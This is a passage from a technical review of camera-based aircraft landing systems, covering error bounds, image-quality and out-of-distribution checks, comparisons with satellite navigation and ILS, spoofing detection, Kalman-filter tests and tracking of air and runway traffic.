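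The bounds for a known orientation assume that the supplied angles are exact. At 2 km, a heading error of 0.1° would shift the computed sideways position by 4.2 m, more than the bound of 2.5 m. It would also raise the residual norm to about 10, so the system would repeatedly reject frames even though the network had made no mistake. A heading error of 0.04° is more dangerous, because most frames would be accepted with the position shifted by 1.7 m, which takes up much of the 2.5 m bound. The solver should instead treat the supplied angles as measurements with their own uncertainty. The resulting bounds would lie between the two columns of the table above.

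All the protection levels come from simulated geometry and noise, not images. Bruvik and colleagues report how large the bounds are, but not how often a real network's errors exceed them. They say operational use would require a limit on the deployed network's fault rate and a check of its calibration, and they plan to test the method on LARD images. Those tests could show how often a network badly misplaces corners and whether these errors occur together.

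### Bounds built from sets of poses

Another family of methods bounds the error without a fault model. In *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, Yang and Pavone (2023) take the set of poses that place every keypoint inside its conformal circle, described earlier, and look for the pose furthest from the estimate. Finding that pose exactly is hard, so they bound the error by solving an easier problem whose answer is never smaller than the true worst case.

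If the example camera's corner errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, circles with a radius of 5.2 pixels would contain all four corners except with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶. At 1 km, the poses consistent with those circles have distances up to about 28 m above or below the estimate, compared with 17 m for the noise part of the protection level at the same probability.

The 28 m bound is 11 m larger than the 17 m bound because it doesn't assume that the four corner errors are independent. It holds however the errors are correlated, since the calculation includes the case in which all four corners lie at the edges of their circles in the most harmful directions. It therefore covers a common shift of 5 pixels, which the residual test can't detect.

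The set does not protect against a corner that is 158 pixels out, so the probability of such an error must be counted within the small failure probability that the guarantee allows. If badly misplaced corners occur in four frames out of 10,000, a set of this kind cannot be guaranteed to 10⁻⁵ unless its circles are large enough to include them. The protection level is calculated on the assumption that such faults happen and that the residual test removes most of them. A set-based system can also detect some faults, because there may be no pose that fits all the circles, but it then needs a calculation of how often a fault goes undetected.

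The guarantees described earlier, from Santa Cruz and Shoukry and from Ladner and colleagues, hold with certainty as long as the image meets their conditions, such as a limit on the number of wrong pixels. Ladner and colleagues' method can also allow for uncertainty in the focal length and the size of the markings, while Bruvik and colleagues treat both as exact when they calculate their protection level.

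Bruvik and colleagues object that set-based methods don't divide an integrity budget among possible faults or connect the result to an alert limit. The connection to an alert limit is easy to add by measuring how far a set extends sideways and comparing that with 12 m. The lack of an integrity budget is more serious, because a safety assessment requires the rate at which images exceed the pixel limit or corners fall outside their circles, and only measurements on real approaches can provide it. Replacing the protection level's assumed rate of 10⁻⁴ requires the same kind of data.

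## Checking image quality and comparing with other instruments

The residual test can pass a frame in which all four corners have moved in a consistent way. Designers can prevent some of these errors by rejecting poor images before the network processes them, and catch others by comparing the camera's pose with readings from instruments that measure position differently.

### Checks on the data

The first checks need the least computation because they don't involve interpreting the picture. The camera numbers each frame, and the computer checks that each number is one higher than the last. A gap in the numbers means frames were lost, and the designer sets how many consecutive losses the system may tolerate. An aircraft at 70 knots flies 1.2 m per frame at 30 frames a second, so if three consecutive frames are lost, it flies about 5 m between images. This check won't detect a frozen picture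 if the electronics that number the frames keep counting after the sensor stops.

The computer then compares the frame's time stamp with its own clock. The limit on the difference depends on how much timing mismatch between the image and the supplied orientation is acceptable. If the aircraft turns at 3° per second, a mismatch of 10 ms causes a heading error of 0.03°. That shifts the example camera's image by 3.9 pixels and the computed sideways position at 1 km by about 0.5 m. The check doesn't detect a constant delay before the camera applies the time stamp, so engineers have to measure that delay on the ground.

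If the picture froze, the position calculated from it would be off by 36 m after one second. To detect this, the computer checks whether consecutive frames are identical, since sensor noise makes genuine frames differ even when nothing moves. A threshold on visible motion would work badly, because at 1 km the near end of the example runway widens by only 0.44 pixels per frame. The check misses a frozen picture if later processing, such as video compression, adds small differences between frames.

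A checksum, a short number calculated from all the pixels, reveals whether a frame was corrupted between the camera and the computer. Both devices calculate it, and the computer rejects the frame if the two results differ. With a 32-bit checksum, about one in 4.3 billion randomly corrupted frames passes this check. The check cannot detect damage that occurs before the camera calculates the checksum, such as a faulty column of pixels.

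### Checks on the picture

The remaining checks measure whether the network can still locate the corners.

| Check | Quantity measured | How to choose the threshold | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Share of pixels that are pure black or pure white | Brighten and darken recorded images until corner errors exceed their limit | A hard shadow that looks like the runway's edge |
| Blur | Width in pixels of the change from dark to light across an edge | Blur sharp images in steps and find where corner errors exceed their limit | A sharp picture from a camera knocked out of alignment |
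| Contrast | Brightness difference between the runway and the ground beside it, divided by the pixel noise | Find the lowest ratio at which the network still locates the corners | Haze over the far corners, if the check measures only the near end |
| Glare | Size of the largest saturated patch and its distance from the runway | Record approaches with the sun at known angles and compare the corner errors | Scattered light that weakens contrast without saturating any pixels |
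| Dirt or water | Sharpness of each small area, averaged over many frames | Use the lowest values recorded with a clean lens over similar scenes | A clear drop that bends the light and shifts a corner without blurring it |

The software should make most of these measurements inside the runway crop. At 2 km on a 3° approach, the example runway fills about 30,000 pixels, or 0.25% of the frame, so it could be completely overexposed without much effect on the frame's average. The dirt check relies on the scene moving behind a fixed spot, so it is less reliable around the point the aircraft is heading for, which stays still in the picture on a steady approach.

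The designer can calculate some limits. Pitching at 3° per second during a 5 ms exposure smears the example camera's image by 1.9 pixels. The designer can shorten the exposure, which increases noise, or reject frames when the inertial unit measures faster rotation.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

An image can pass all these checks and still be unlike anything in the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list three causes: equipment faults, such as a camera that produces blurred images; changes in the environment; and training data that under-represents some conditions.

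Some detectors for such images compare simple image statistics with those of the training set. Others use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, which usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. A third kind examines the landing network's internal features, and a fourth uses its confidence score or the disagreement between several networks. Dario and colleagues reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for checks on the image alone. They call checks on the network's features or output "out-of-model-scope" monitoring, because those checks look for signs that this particular network is failing.

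Their image check measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. They fitted a distribution to each quantity in the training images and rejected any image with an extreme value, such as one in the outermost 1%. They tested this on LARD images with a small runway detector, counting its output as wrong if it missed the runway, drew a false box or placed the box too inaccurately. Their figures give the following rates.

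| Test images | Detector wrong | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |
| Slightly brightened | 28% | 85% | 80% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Slight noise | 32% | 100% | Nearly 100% |

In every row, the check rejects similar shares of correct and wrong images. It responds to unusual images, which the detector doesn't necessarily get wrong. In strong fog, the detector was right on 71% of images, but the check rejected nearly all of them. Dario and colleagues consider such losses acceptable because these conditions are rare. Rejection is also the right response if fog is outside the ODD, since nobody has shown that the network is safe there. Frosted blur, which most resembles a dirty or wet lens, is more worrying because the check missed 84% of the resulting errors.

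Familiar images can cause errors too. Hodge and colleagues distinguish errors caused by gaps in the data from those that arise in well-covered conditions because of the network's structure or training. For example, if a network has learned to rely on the grass beside the runway, an ordinary picture of a runway surrounded by sand could mislead it, and measuring brightness would not reveal the problem.

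Dario and colleagues also tested a check on the network's features. It records the range of values in the last layer when the detector is right, and rejects detections with values outside that range. On unaltered images, it caught 20% of the errors and rejected 8% of the correct images, which separated errors from correct images better than the image check did. On very noisy images, it missed 94% of the errors. Together with the image check and a check that the aircraft was within the approach ranges, it rejected 41% of the unaltered images, but the share of wrong results among the accepted images fell only from 20% to 18%. A better detector might give different rates, but these checks are far from good enough to control a landing.

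*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* describes a more detailed feature check, which breaks down a corner network's internal features into 512 recurring patterns and uses 34 of them to judge whether the network has found a runway. The check scored 0.96, meaning that it ranks a random image containing the runway above a random image without it 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

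The images without a runway were crops that left out all four corners, so the result shows that the check usually detects a missing runway, but not whether it detects a corner the network has misplaced. The check could also miss many bad images despite its score of 0.96. If its outputs for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected 1% of the good images would miss 44% of the bad ones.

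### A comparison with satellite position

Checks on the image can't confirm the pose, so designers also compare it with other instruments. The software first converts both positions to the same moment and the same point on the aircraft. It then rejects the result if

|y_cam − y_sat| > k · √(σ_cam² + σ_sat²)

where y_cam and y_sat are the sideways positions from the camera and the satellite receiver, and σ_cam and σ_sat are their standard deviations. The multiplier k sets the false-alarm rate, provided the errors are independent and Gaussian.

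Suppose the example camera is 1 km from the runway threshold and takes its orientation from an inertial unit. Corner errors of 1 pixel contribute 0.10 m to the sideways standard deviation, as calculated earlier, and a heading uncertainty of 0.05° contributes 0.87 m. Together they give σ_cam = 0.88 m. If σ_sat is 1.5 m, the expected standard deviation of the difference is 1.74 m. A false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ requires k = 4.42, which sets the alarm limit at 7.7 m, so a difference of 5 m would not raise an alarm.

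If the camera's position were wrong by 12 m, the provisional limit derived earlier, the comparison would miss the error about one time in 150. The automatic landing example allowed the check to miss only one error in 100,000, and this comparison meets that requirement only for errors of 15 m or more. To meet it for a 12 m error, the satellite standard deviation would have to be at most about 1.1 m. Repeating the comparison on every frame helps little, because satellite and heading errors change slowly.

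The same method can detect an error in the runway width, which barely affects the residuals. In the earlier example, a 1 m width error made the distance 20 m too short at 1 km. With a camera standard deviation of 3.8 m along the track, the threshold is 18 m, and the comparison would reject about two-thirds of the frames.

### What the other instruments can check

If the solver estimates both position and orientation from the runway's four corners, an inertial unit can check the camera's orientation only roughly, because the corners determine roll and yaw poorly. If the solver instead takes orientation from the inertial unit, comparing the two can't reveal an orientation error. A heading error then causes a sideways position error, which can be detected only by comparison with another position source.

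A radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly below, not above the runway. On a 3° approach, 1 km from the threshold, the camera should give a height of 52 m above the runway. If the ground there is 10 m lower than the runway, the altimeter will correctly read 62 m. Comparing the two therefore requires a terrain profile, and errors in that profile widen the expected spread of the differences. The comparison also can't reveal sideways errors.

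An ILS receiver reports angles from the centreline and the glide slope, so the software has to convert the camera's position estimate into the same angles. If the centreline transmitter stands 300 m beyond the far end of the example runway, a 12 m sideways error at 1 km from the threshold is an angle of 0.16°. ILS is a good independent check because it uses neither satellites nor the runway database. However, large vehicles and aircraft can distort its beams, and many of the runways where a camera would be most useful have no ILS.

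### Errors that instruments share

A comparison reveals an error only if the two instruments don't share it.

| Error | What can expose it | What may share it |
|---|---|---|
| All corners shifted sideways | Satellite position or ILS | A second camera running the same network |
| Wrong runway width | Satellite distance | A second camera using the same database |
| Wrong inertial heading | Satellite position or ILS | A second camera using the same heading |
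| Wrong runway elevation | Camera or ILS | Satellite and radio altimeter heights relative to the runway |
| Wrong runway selected | An ILS tuned separately to the assigned runway | Camera and satellite guidance that take the runway from one flight plan |

A majority vote can fail if the runway elevation in the database is wrong. The software calculates the aircraft's height above the runway in two ways that both use this elevation. It subtracts the elevation from the satellite height, and it also subtracts it from the sum of the radio altimeter reading and the terrain height. If the database elevation is 5 m too high, both results are 5 m too low and agree with each other. The camera measures from the visible runway and may be right, but a majority vote would reject its result. On a 3° slope, an error of 5 m moves the landing point by 95 m.

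Calibration can also create a shared error. *Vision-Aided RAIM* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) treated three landmarks near an airport as extra satellites and tested all the distances together. In simulations of an airport where mountains hide some satellites, this raised the chance of detecting a 50 m error in one satellite's distance from 84.3% to 97.5%. The simulations used Gaussian errors instead of processing real images.

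Landmark errors of a few centimetres could cause distance errors of several metres, so Fu and colleagues calibrated the camera against GPS at the start of the approach, when more satellites were visible. Any GPS error at that moment carries over into the camera's measurements, so the camera and GPS could later agree while both were wrong.

Developers can look for such errors in a simulator. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates approaches to six runways with inertial measurements and two cameras. A user can create a database fault by changing the stored runway data without changing the scene, or change the camera's calibration without updating the values the navigation software uses. A developer could inject one fault at a time and record which comparisons it affects. The present version covers mainly straight approaches. Each pixel spans about 1 m at a distance of 1 km, so the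 simulator can't reproduce the fine errors of the example camera.

The two simulated cameras are 1 m apart, which in principle lets them measure distance without knowing the runway's width. But at 1 km, the runway's position differs by less than a pixel between the two images, and an error of a tenth of a pixel changes the measured distance by about 100 m.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming obscures satellite signals with radio noise. The receiver usually loses its position, so the crew know they need another source. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeits, and the receiver may keep reporting a plausible but wrong position. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) explains that an attacker can match the timing of the real signals and gradually overpower them. In some aircraft, the false position also corrupts the inertial reference system,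 so two instruments that seem independent can fail together.

*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) groups defences against GNSS spoofing into integrity checks in the receiver, analysis of the radio signal, and comparison with other sensors. Integrity checks alone are not enough, because an attacker can make all the false distances consistent. In the simulated drone attack in *MIXED-SENSE* (2024), a second drone replayed satellite signals along a path chosen to keep the residuals below the alarm threshold. Replay attacks have also worked against Galileo's authenticated signals, because the copied messages are genuine. *MIXED-SENSE* detected the simulated attack by using a network of ground cameras as an outside source of position.

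An onboard camera can provide a similar check. The survey *UAVs Path Deviation Attacks* (2021) describes drone systems that compare the speed or path estimated from camera images with the satellite data. A slow attack is harder to detect. A false position that drifts sideways at 0.2 m per second takes 38 seconds to reach the 7.7 m threshold in the earlier example. The survey also calls for research into simultaneous attacks on satellite navigation and the camera.

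The camera offers this protection only if it doesn't depend on satellite navigation. Daedalean's prototype used GPS to help choose the runway, and the approach-range check of Dario and colleagues assumes a position from a sensor like GPS. A spoofed position could make the prototype look for the wrong runway and the check reject good images.

### When two instruments disagree

If the camera and the satellite receiver disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. Past failure rates are a weak guide to which is at fault. At the GPS failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, a failure would begin during about 1.7 in a million 60-second approaches. Bruvik and colleagues assume a corner fault in about four frames in 10,000, which would make the camera about 240 times as likely as the receiver to be at fault in a given frame. But if spoofing affected one approach in 100, the receiver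 would be 25 times as likely as the camera to be wrong. Spoofing has no stable rate, because it depends on where the aircraft is and what an attacker intends.

Camera fault rates also vary. A 2022 review of visual navigation integrity, which Bruvik and colleagues summarise, lists dependence on the environment, wrongly matched features and uncertain perception among the main challenges. *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023) therefore allows the camera to contribute to an air taxi's position only if the camera system meets the integrity requirement by itself. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because the industry lacks standard methods for assessing a vision system's integrity.

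Other methods try to limit the harm from faulty measurements without first deciding which instrument is right. *A Particle Filtering Framework for Integrity Risk of GNSS-Camera Sensor Fusion* (2021) represents each instrument's estimate as a spread of possible positions. It uses the difference between the two spreads to limit the influence of faulty measurements and to bound the probability of hazardous misleading information. *IM-GIV* (2024) classifies faults in combined satellite, inertial and camera navigation and calculates an error bound for each type. Such bounds depend on assumptions about which faults can occur together.

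When the camera and satellite positions disagree, the most direct way to identify the faulty one is to compare both with a third independent instrument. Where there is no ILS, the inertial unit can carry the position forward from when the two last agreed. If one of them suddenly jumps, it will differ from this prediction. A slow divergence is harder to resolve because the prediction drifts too. With a sideways speed error of 0.2 m per second, the prediction would be 12 m off after a minute, as far as the spoofed position in the earlier example.

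## Tracking the runway and the traffic on it

A single frame shows where the runway and other aircraft appear, but a landing system also needs to know how they are moving, and it has to keep working when the network misses a frame. It therefore combines results from successive frames into a track, an estimate of one object's position and motion. The runway is easier to track because there is only one, it doesn't move, and a database gives its dimensions. Other aircraft and vehicles can appear anywhere, in any number and in many sizes.

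### Prediction and update

For the sideways position alone, the Kalman filter described earlier makes the prediction

y⁻ = y + v · Δt  and  P⁻ = P + Q

where y is the latest estimate, v is the sideways speed from the inertial unit and Δt is the time since the last measurement. P is the variance of the estimate (its standard deviation squared), and Q is the variance added because the speed isn't known exactly. The minus sign marks values from before the new measurement. When the camera supplies a new position z with variance R, the filter calculates

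K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R),  y = y⁻ + K · (z − y⁻)  and  P = (1 − K) · P⁻

The gain, K, is the share of the gap between measurement and prediction that the filter corrects. Suppose the camera measures once a second with a standard deviation of 1 m, and Q is 0.05 m². The gain settles at 0.2, and the standard deviation of the estimate settles at 0.45 m. A measurement 2 m to the right of the prediction then moves the estimate 0.4 m to the right.

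The gap z − y⁻ is called the innovation, and it provides another check on the camera. The residual test compares the corners within one frame, while the innovation test compares a new position with the ones before it. The filter rejects the measurement if

(z − y⁻)² / (P⁻ + R) > γ

where γ comes from the chi-squared distribution. For a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵, γ is 19.5 for one coordinate and 25.9 for three tested together. In the example, a sudden jump of 12 m gives a value of 115 and fails the test. A jump of 5 m gives 20, so with noise it would fail only about half the time.

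### Slow drifts and repeated errors

A slowly growing error can pass this test because each update moves the estimate towards the faulty measurements. Suppose the network gradually shifts from detecting the runway's edge to detecting a nearby line, so that the measured position drifts by 0.2 m per second. The innovation levels off at 1 m, which adds only 0.8 to a test value whose limit is 19.5. After a minute, the measurement is 12 m off and the estimate is 11.2 m off, but the filter's reported standard deviation is still 0.45 m. The test has about a 1% chance of raising an alarm within that minute.

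The test can then prolong the error by rejecting correct measurements. If the network returns to the true edge, its measurement differs from the estimate by 11 m and fails the test. The filter's uncertainty grows with each rejection, but in this example the filter would typically take more than a minute to accept a correct position again. Designers therefore need a rule for repeated rejections, such as declaring the position unusable and restarting the filter.

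Averaging the innovations over a longer period makes a drift easier to detect, because the noise averages out. An average over the first 40 seconds would reveal a drift of 0.2 m per second about three times in four, but by then the estimate would be 7 m off. This check would usually miss a drift of 0.05 m per second, which would put the estimate nearly 3 m off after a minute.

Errors that repeat from frame to frame make the filter underestimate its uncertainty, because it treats each frame as new evidence. At 30 frames a second, 3 seconds of video contain 90 frames. If all 90 share one error with a standard deviation of 1 m, averaging them doesn't reduce it, but a filter that assumes independent errors would calculate a standard deviation of 0.11 m. If the filter then combined this result with a satellite position that has a standard deviation of 1.5 m, it would give the satellite position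 a weight of 0.5% instead of the correct 31%. The innovation test would not reveal the mistake, because the prediction and the measurement contain the same error.

The second joint study by EASA and Daedalean, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), discusses these assumptions and treats the network as a noisy sensor. The filter requires errors that average zero, have a known covariance and are uncorrelated over time, though they need not be Gaussian. An isolated mistake that would vanish if one pixel changed meets these requirements, but errors from conditions with little training data do not, because the next frame shows the same conditions. The study therefore recommends that developers check the average error separately in different parts of the operating conditions and correct the training data where that average isn't zero.

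### From detections to tracks

A system that tracks traffic must determine which detections belong to the same object. Cima and colleagues describe a system that detects aircraft and drones with a neural network, processing each frame separately. It then builds the tracks with conventional software, which makes the safety analysis easier.

The software first subtracts the camera's movement, so that a stationary object doesn't appear to move when the aircraft turns. It then predicts where each existing track should appear and matches new detections to these predictions, a step called association. A common method chooses the set of prediction-detection pairs with the smallest total distance. A detection that matches no track starts a tentative one. Once enough further detections match it, the software confirms the track and sends it to the pilot or autopilot. If the network misses the object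 for a few frames, the software extrapolates its position. If the misses continue, it deletes the track.

Distant objects are hard to associate between frames because they appear so small. Many trackers match two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 4 × 4 pixels are 2 pixels apart both horizontally and vertically, this measure is only 0.14, although they may well show the same aircraft. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by training the network to predict how far each object has moved since the last frame. The software subtracts this movement from the object's current position and checks whether a track was close to the resulting position.

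The most dangerous objects often move the least in the image. An aircraft on a steady collision course stays at the same point in the picture and only grows. *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course* (2021) contains 55,521 images of such approaches towards a camera on the ground and identifies them as a failure case for methods that look for differences between frames. The same applies to a vehicle parked where the landing aircraft is heading. At 70 m/s, the image of a 5 m wide vehicle 1 km away widens by less than 0.1 pixels per frame in the example camera.

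### Confirming a track

A three-of-five rule confirms a track when the network detects the object in at least three of five consecutive frames. If the network detects something in any one frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the probability of confirmation in a given window is

P = 10 · p³ · (1 − p)² + 5 · p⁴ · (1 − p) + p⁵

If the false detection rate at one place in the picture is 1%, the probability of a false track there under this rule is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times lower. If the network detects a real object in 90% of frames, the probability of tracking it is 99.1%, so the miss rate falls from 10% to 0.9%.

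The number of false tracks also depends on the number of windows. At 10 frames a second, a new window begins 36,000 times an hour, so one place in the picture could produce up to 0.35 false tracks an hour. The system in *CoDANN II* divides a 12-megapixel picture into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels, and at least 54 tiles are needed to cover it. If each tile had a false detection rate of 1%, there could be up to 19 false tracks an hour across the whole picture.

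Most of the benefit disappears when frames are correlated. Cima and colleagues show a network that misclassified a traffic cone as a helicopter, apparently because the cone resembled the part below the rotor of the helicopters in its training images. A cone misclassified in one frame will probably be misclassified in the next four. If every false detection lasted for the whole window, the false-track rate would be 1%, the same as for single frames. If only a tenth of them lasted, the rate would still be about 0.1%, a hundred times the figure for independent frames. Misses that last for whole windows, such as those from the glare described earlier, likewise leave the detection rate at 90%.

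Confirmation also takes time. At one frame a second, the third detection comes 2 to 4 seconds after the first, and an aircraft at 70 m/s flies 140 to 280 m in that time. At 10 frames a second, it flies only 14 to 28 m, but the frames are more alike. If detection errors stayed correlated for 3 seconds, as the runway network's errors roughly did, five independent frames would span 12 seconds, or 840 m of flight. Designers therefore have to measure the correlation before choosing the confirmation rule.

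### Measures that matter for safety

| Measure | Definition | Effect of a poor value |
|---|---|---|
| Range at first confirmed track | Distance to the object when the system first reports it | Too little time to avoid it |
| Missed tracks | Share of objects that the system never confirms, or confirms too late to avoid | A collision without any warning |
| False tracks per hour | Confirmed tracks of things that aren't traffic | Needless manoeuvres, or a crew that ignores warnings |
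| Identity switches | Times a track's label moves to another object or one object gets a new label | Lost motion history and a wrong predicted path |
| Position error | Distance between the reported and true positions | A vehicle beside the runway reported as on it, or the reverse |
| Velocity error | Difference between the reported and true speed and direction | A wrong estimate of whether and when paths will cross |

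As with the runway's width, a single image gives the distance to another aircraft only if the system knows that aircraft's true size. The time to the closest approach doesn't require the object's true size, and Ghosh and colleagues estimate it from how fast the object's box grows. If a is the area of the box at two times t₁ and t₂, the remaining time is

t = (t₂ − t₁) / (√(a₂ / a₁) − 1)

If a box grows from 15 to 16.7 pixels wide in one second while keeping its shape, 9 seconds remain until contact. An error of one pixel in the second width would change that estimate to 5.6 or 22 seconds, so the software has to smooth the measurements over many frames, which adds delay.

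Benchmarks usually report averages over frames, such as recall, the share of objects that the network detects. These averages can hide late detection. Suppose two networks each have a recall of 50% while an aircraft flies towards an obstacle for 60 seconds at 70 m/s, starting 4.2 km away. The first detects the obstacle in every other frame, so a tracker that requires detections in three of five frames confirms it almost immediately. The second detects nothing for 30 seconds and then detects the obstacle in every frame, so the track first appears at about 2.1 km.

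The choice of test images can also hide late detection. If a dataset contains many close objects, a network can score well on it even if it detects objects only when there is little time left to act.

### Evidence on airborne traffic

*CoDANN II* is most useful for its system design and hazard assessment. It covers two uses of the tracks: a display that advises a pilot, and an autonomous aircraft that acts on them. If the display fails without warning while another aircraft is on a collision course, the failure is rated hazardous, because the pilot may not see the other aircraft in time. In the autonomous aircraft, the same failure is rated catastrophic, as is a misleading track, which could make the aircraft pitch down near the ground. The public version omits the tracker analysis, fault tree and assurance levels for confidentiality reasons, so outsiders can't check how much the tracker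 reduces the network's error rate.

Amazon's *Airborne Object Tracking Dataset* provides real images for measuring such rates. It contains 4,943 flight sequences of about two minutes each, recorded at 10 frames a second, with more than 5.9 million images. Over half of the images show no airborne object, so they are useful for counting false alarms. In the accompanying competition, a detection counted if the system tracked the object for three seconds before it came within 300 m, and Amazon allowed at most one false alarm every two hours. This is a better test than average recall because it includes a deadline. But two aircraft flying head-on at 70 m/s each would close a 300 m gap in about 2 seconds, so a system could pass and still leave almost no time to turn.

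Ghosh and colleagues trained AirTrack on 90% of this dataset and tested it on held-out sequences and their own flights. AirTrack aligns successive frames, searches the full-resolution image, runs a second detector on the four most promising areas, and uses another network to reject false detections. The researchers required three seconds of tracking before the object came within 2,000 ft (610 m), a stricter deadline than the competition's.

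| Measure | Without the network that rejects false detections | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall per frame | 48% | 46% |
| Encounters tracked before the deadline | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| False detections per image | 0.0111 | 0.0018 |
| Identity switches per image | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |

AirTrack tracked 96% of encounters in time, so its low recall understates its performance. Its error rates per image make it look better than it is, because at 10 frames a second, 0.0018 false detections per image amount to 65 an hour, and 0.0009 identity switches to 32 an hour. The false detections aren't necessarily confirmed tracks, so the competition's limit of one false alarm every two hours doesn't apply to them directly.

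AirTrack's recall stayed above 95% out to 700 m. This doesn't give the share of aircraft tracked, because a network that missed one aircraft in 20 in every frame and never missed the others would also have 95% recall. The flight tests put the system on a Cessna near airports and on a drone flying towards a helicopter at a different height. The published totals combine these results with those from the dataset, so they don't show whether performance fell in the new conditions.

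Simulation can test whether late detections lead to near-collisions. In *AVOIDDS*, Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) generated 72,000 images of three aircraft types in X-Plane, covering six types of cloud and four regions. Their detector reached an average precision of 0.866. They then ran it in 8,640 simulated encounters, each designed to bring the aircraft within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically unless one of them manoeuvred.

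Conditions with higher detection scores generally had fewer near-collisions. One exception was the Boeing 737, which had the highest detection score but a near-collision rate between those of the two smaller aircraft. One possible reason is that 63% of the images show aircraft within 500 m. Two aircraft flying head-on at 65 m/s each would close that distance in under 4 seconds, so the score is a poor measure of early detection. The encounter test also leaves out position errors, because once the network detects the other aircraft, the simulator gets that aircraft's position by interrogating it, not by measuring the image.

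More recent work includes *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), on camera-based avoidance at high speed, and *AutoODD* (2025), which searches automatically for conditions in which AirTrack fails. Such a search is useful because average scores can hide failures that appear only when particular weather, light and background coincide. As with the simulator searches described earlier, the number of failures it finds doesn't measure the failure rate in service. Both papers concern airborne traffic, so neither provides evidence about vehicles on a runway.

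### What the detect-and-avoid standards cover

*Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (F3442, 2025), from the US-based international standards body ASTM, covers encounters between small drones and crewed aircraft. It applies to drones up to 25 ft (8 m) across that fly below 100 knots in lower-risk airspace, and it assumes at most one encounter every four days on average. It sets safety thresholds for the whole system without prescribing a sensor.

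According to Ghosh and colleagues, the 2020 edition of the standard required a tracking probability above 95% at the necessary range, a distance error within 15% and a limit on angular rate error. The necessary range depends on how fast the drone flies and turns. For an angular rate error of 0.9° per second, they list 703 m for a drone that flies at 60 knots and turns at 31.5° per second, and 963 m for one that turns at a third of that rate. They conclude that AirTrack meets the standard for the faster-turning drone and one other type.

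That conclusion is generous. The edition didn't specify how to calculate the tracking probability, so they used recall per frame. They also compared the 15% limit with the median distance error, which half of all errors exceed. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) now sets out test methods and measures for showing compliance. The thresholds may still change, because ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* includes a review of the risk ratios. A risk ratio is the probability of a collision when the system is used divided by the probability when it isn't.

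For larger unmanned aircraft, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Electro-Optical/Infrared (EO/IR) Sensor Systems* (DO-387, 2021) sets requirements for cameras used to detect traffic without a working transponder. The main one is the declaration range, the distance at which the sensor must report an aircraft so that the remote pilot can stay well clear of it. This is the right kind of requirement for safety because it limits how late the sensor can report an aircraft. NASA ran the analysis and simulations behind these ranges. It also studied how errors that persist over time affect the result, which matters for the same reason as in the runway filter.

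DO-387 covers approach and departure but excludes surface operations and the traffic pattern that pilots fly by eye around an airport. DO-365C, the wider RTCA standard for detect-and-avoid systems, has the same exclusions. F3442 excludes terrain and obstacles. A landing system could therefore meet all three standards without any evidence that it can detect a truck on the runway.

### Objects on the runway

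There is little evidence on detecting objects on the runway. Amazon's dataset labels airborne objects, *AVOIDDS* places its aircraft in the air, and the AirTrack flights tested encounters with other aircraft. Daedalean's traffic system suppresses its output below 300 ft because vehicles and aircraft on the ground could trigger false alerts during take-off and landing. On a 3° approach at 70 m/s, an aircraft descends through 300 ft about 1.7 km, or 25 seconds, before the touchdown point, so the system would give no alerts during the part of the landing when a warning about the runway matters most.

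Results for airborne traffic probably overstate how well objects on the ground would be detected. AirTrack's recall was 59% for aircraft above the horizon and 36% for those below it, where buildings, fields and roads clutter the background. From a landing aircraft, an object on the runway is always below the horizon, among painted markings and tyre marks.

A designer can estimate how far away the network must detect an object during landing. Suppose the aircraft must start to climb away by a height of 30 m, which it reaches 570 m before touchdown. Confirming the track takes 2 seconds and starting the climb takes 3, which adds 350 m at 70 m/s. The network therefore has to detect an object at the touchdown point from about 920 m. At that distance, a vehicle 2 m wide covers 16 pixels in the example camera, and a piece of debris 30 cm wide covers 2.4. If the touchdown point is 300 m beyond the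 threshold, fitting the runway into a 224-pixel crop would shrink the vehicle to 6 pixels and the debris to less than one, so obstacle detection has to use the original picture, not the crop made for locating corners.

Tracking objects on a runway has one advantage over tracking them in the air. On flat ground, each row of the image corresponds to one distance, so the system can estimate how far away an object is without knowing its size. But each row covers much more ground at the far end of the runway, as shown earlier, so the camera can locate a vehicle quite precisely near the threshold but not at the far end.

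To show that such a system works, a developer would have to fly approaches to a closed runway with real objects on it. Showing with 95% confidence that the system detects at least 95% of vehicles in time would require 59 independent approaches without a miss. Repeating this for three kinds of object in four kinds of light would take 708 approaches, and the system might still miss one object in 20.

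## Deciding to land or go around, and trying the system in flight

The checks described so far give separate results, such as whether a frame arrived intact, whether the corners fit the runway and whether the estimated position matches the satellite receiver's. A pilot or autopilot needs a single answer, which Balduzzi and colleagues produce with two functions. One switches the guidance on or off based on its estimated uncertainty and the aircraft's position. Because a loss of guidance may be temporary, the other uses the last known position to determine whether the landing should end.

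### Turning the checks into one decision

A designer can build this logic from three states.

| State | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | Every check passes and every error bound is below its alert limit | The approach continues |
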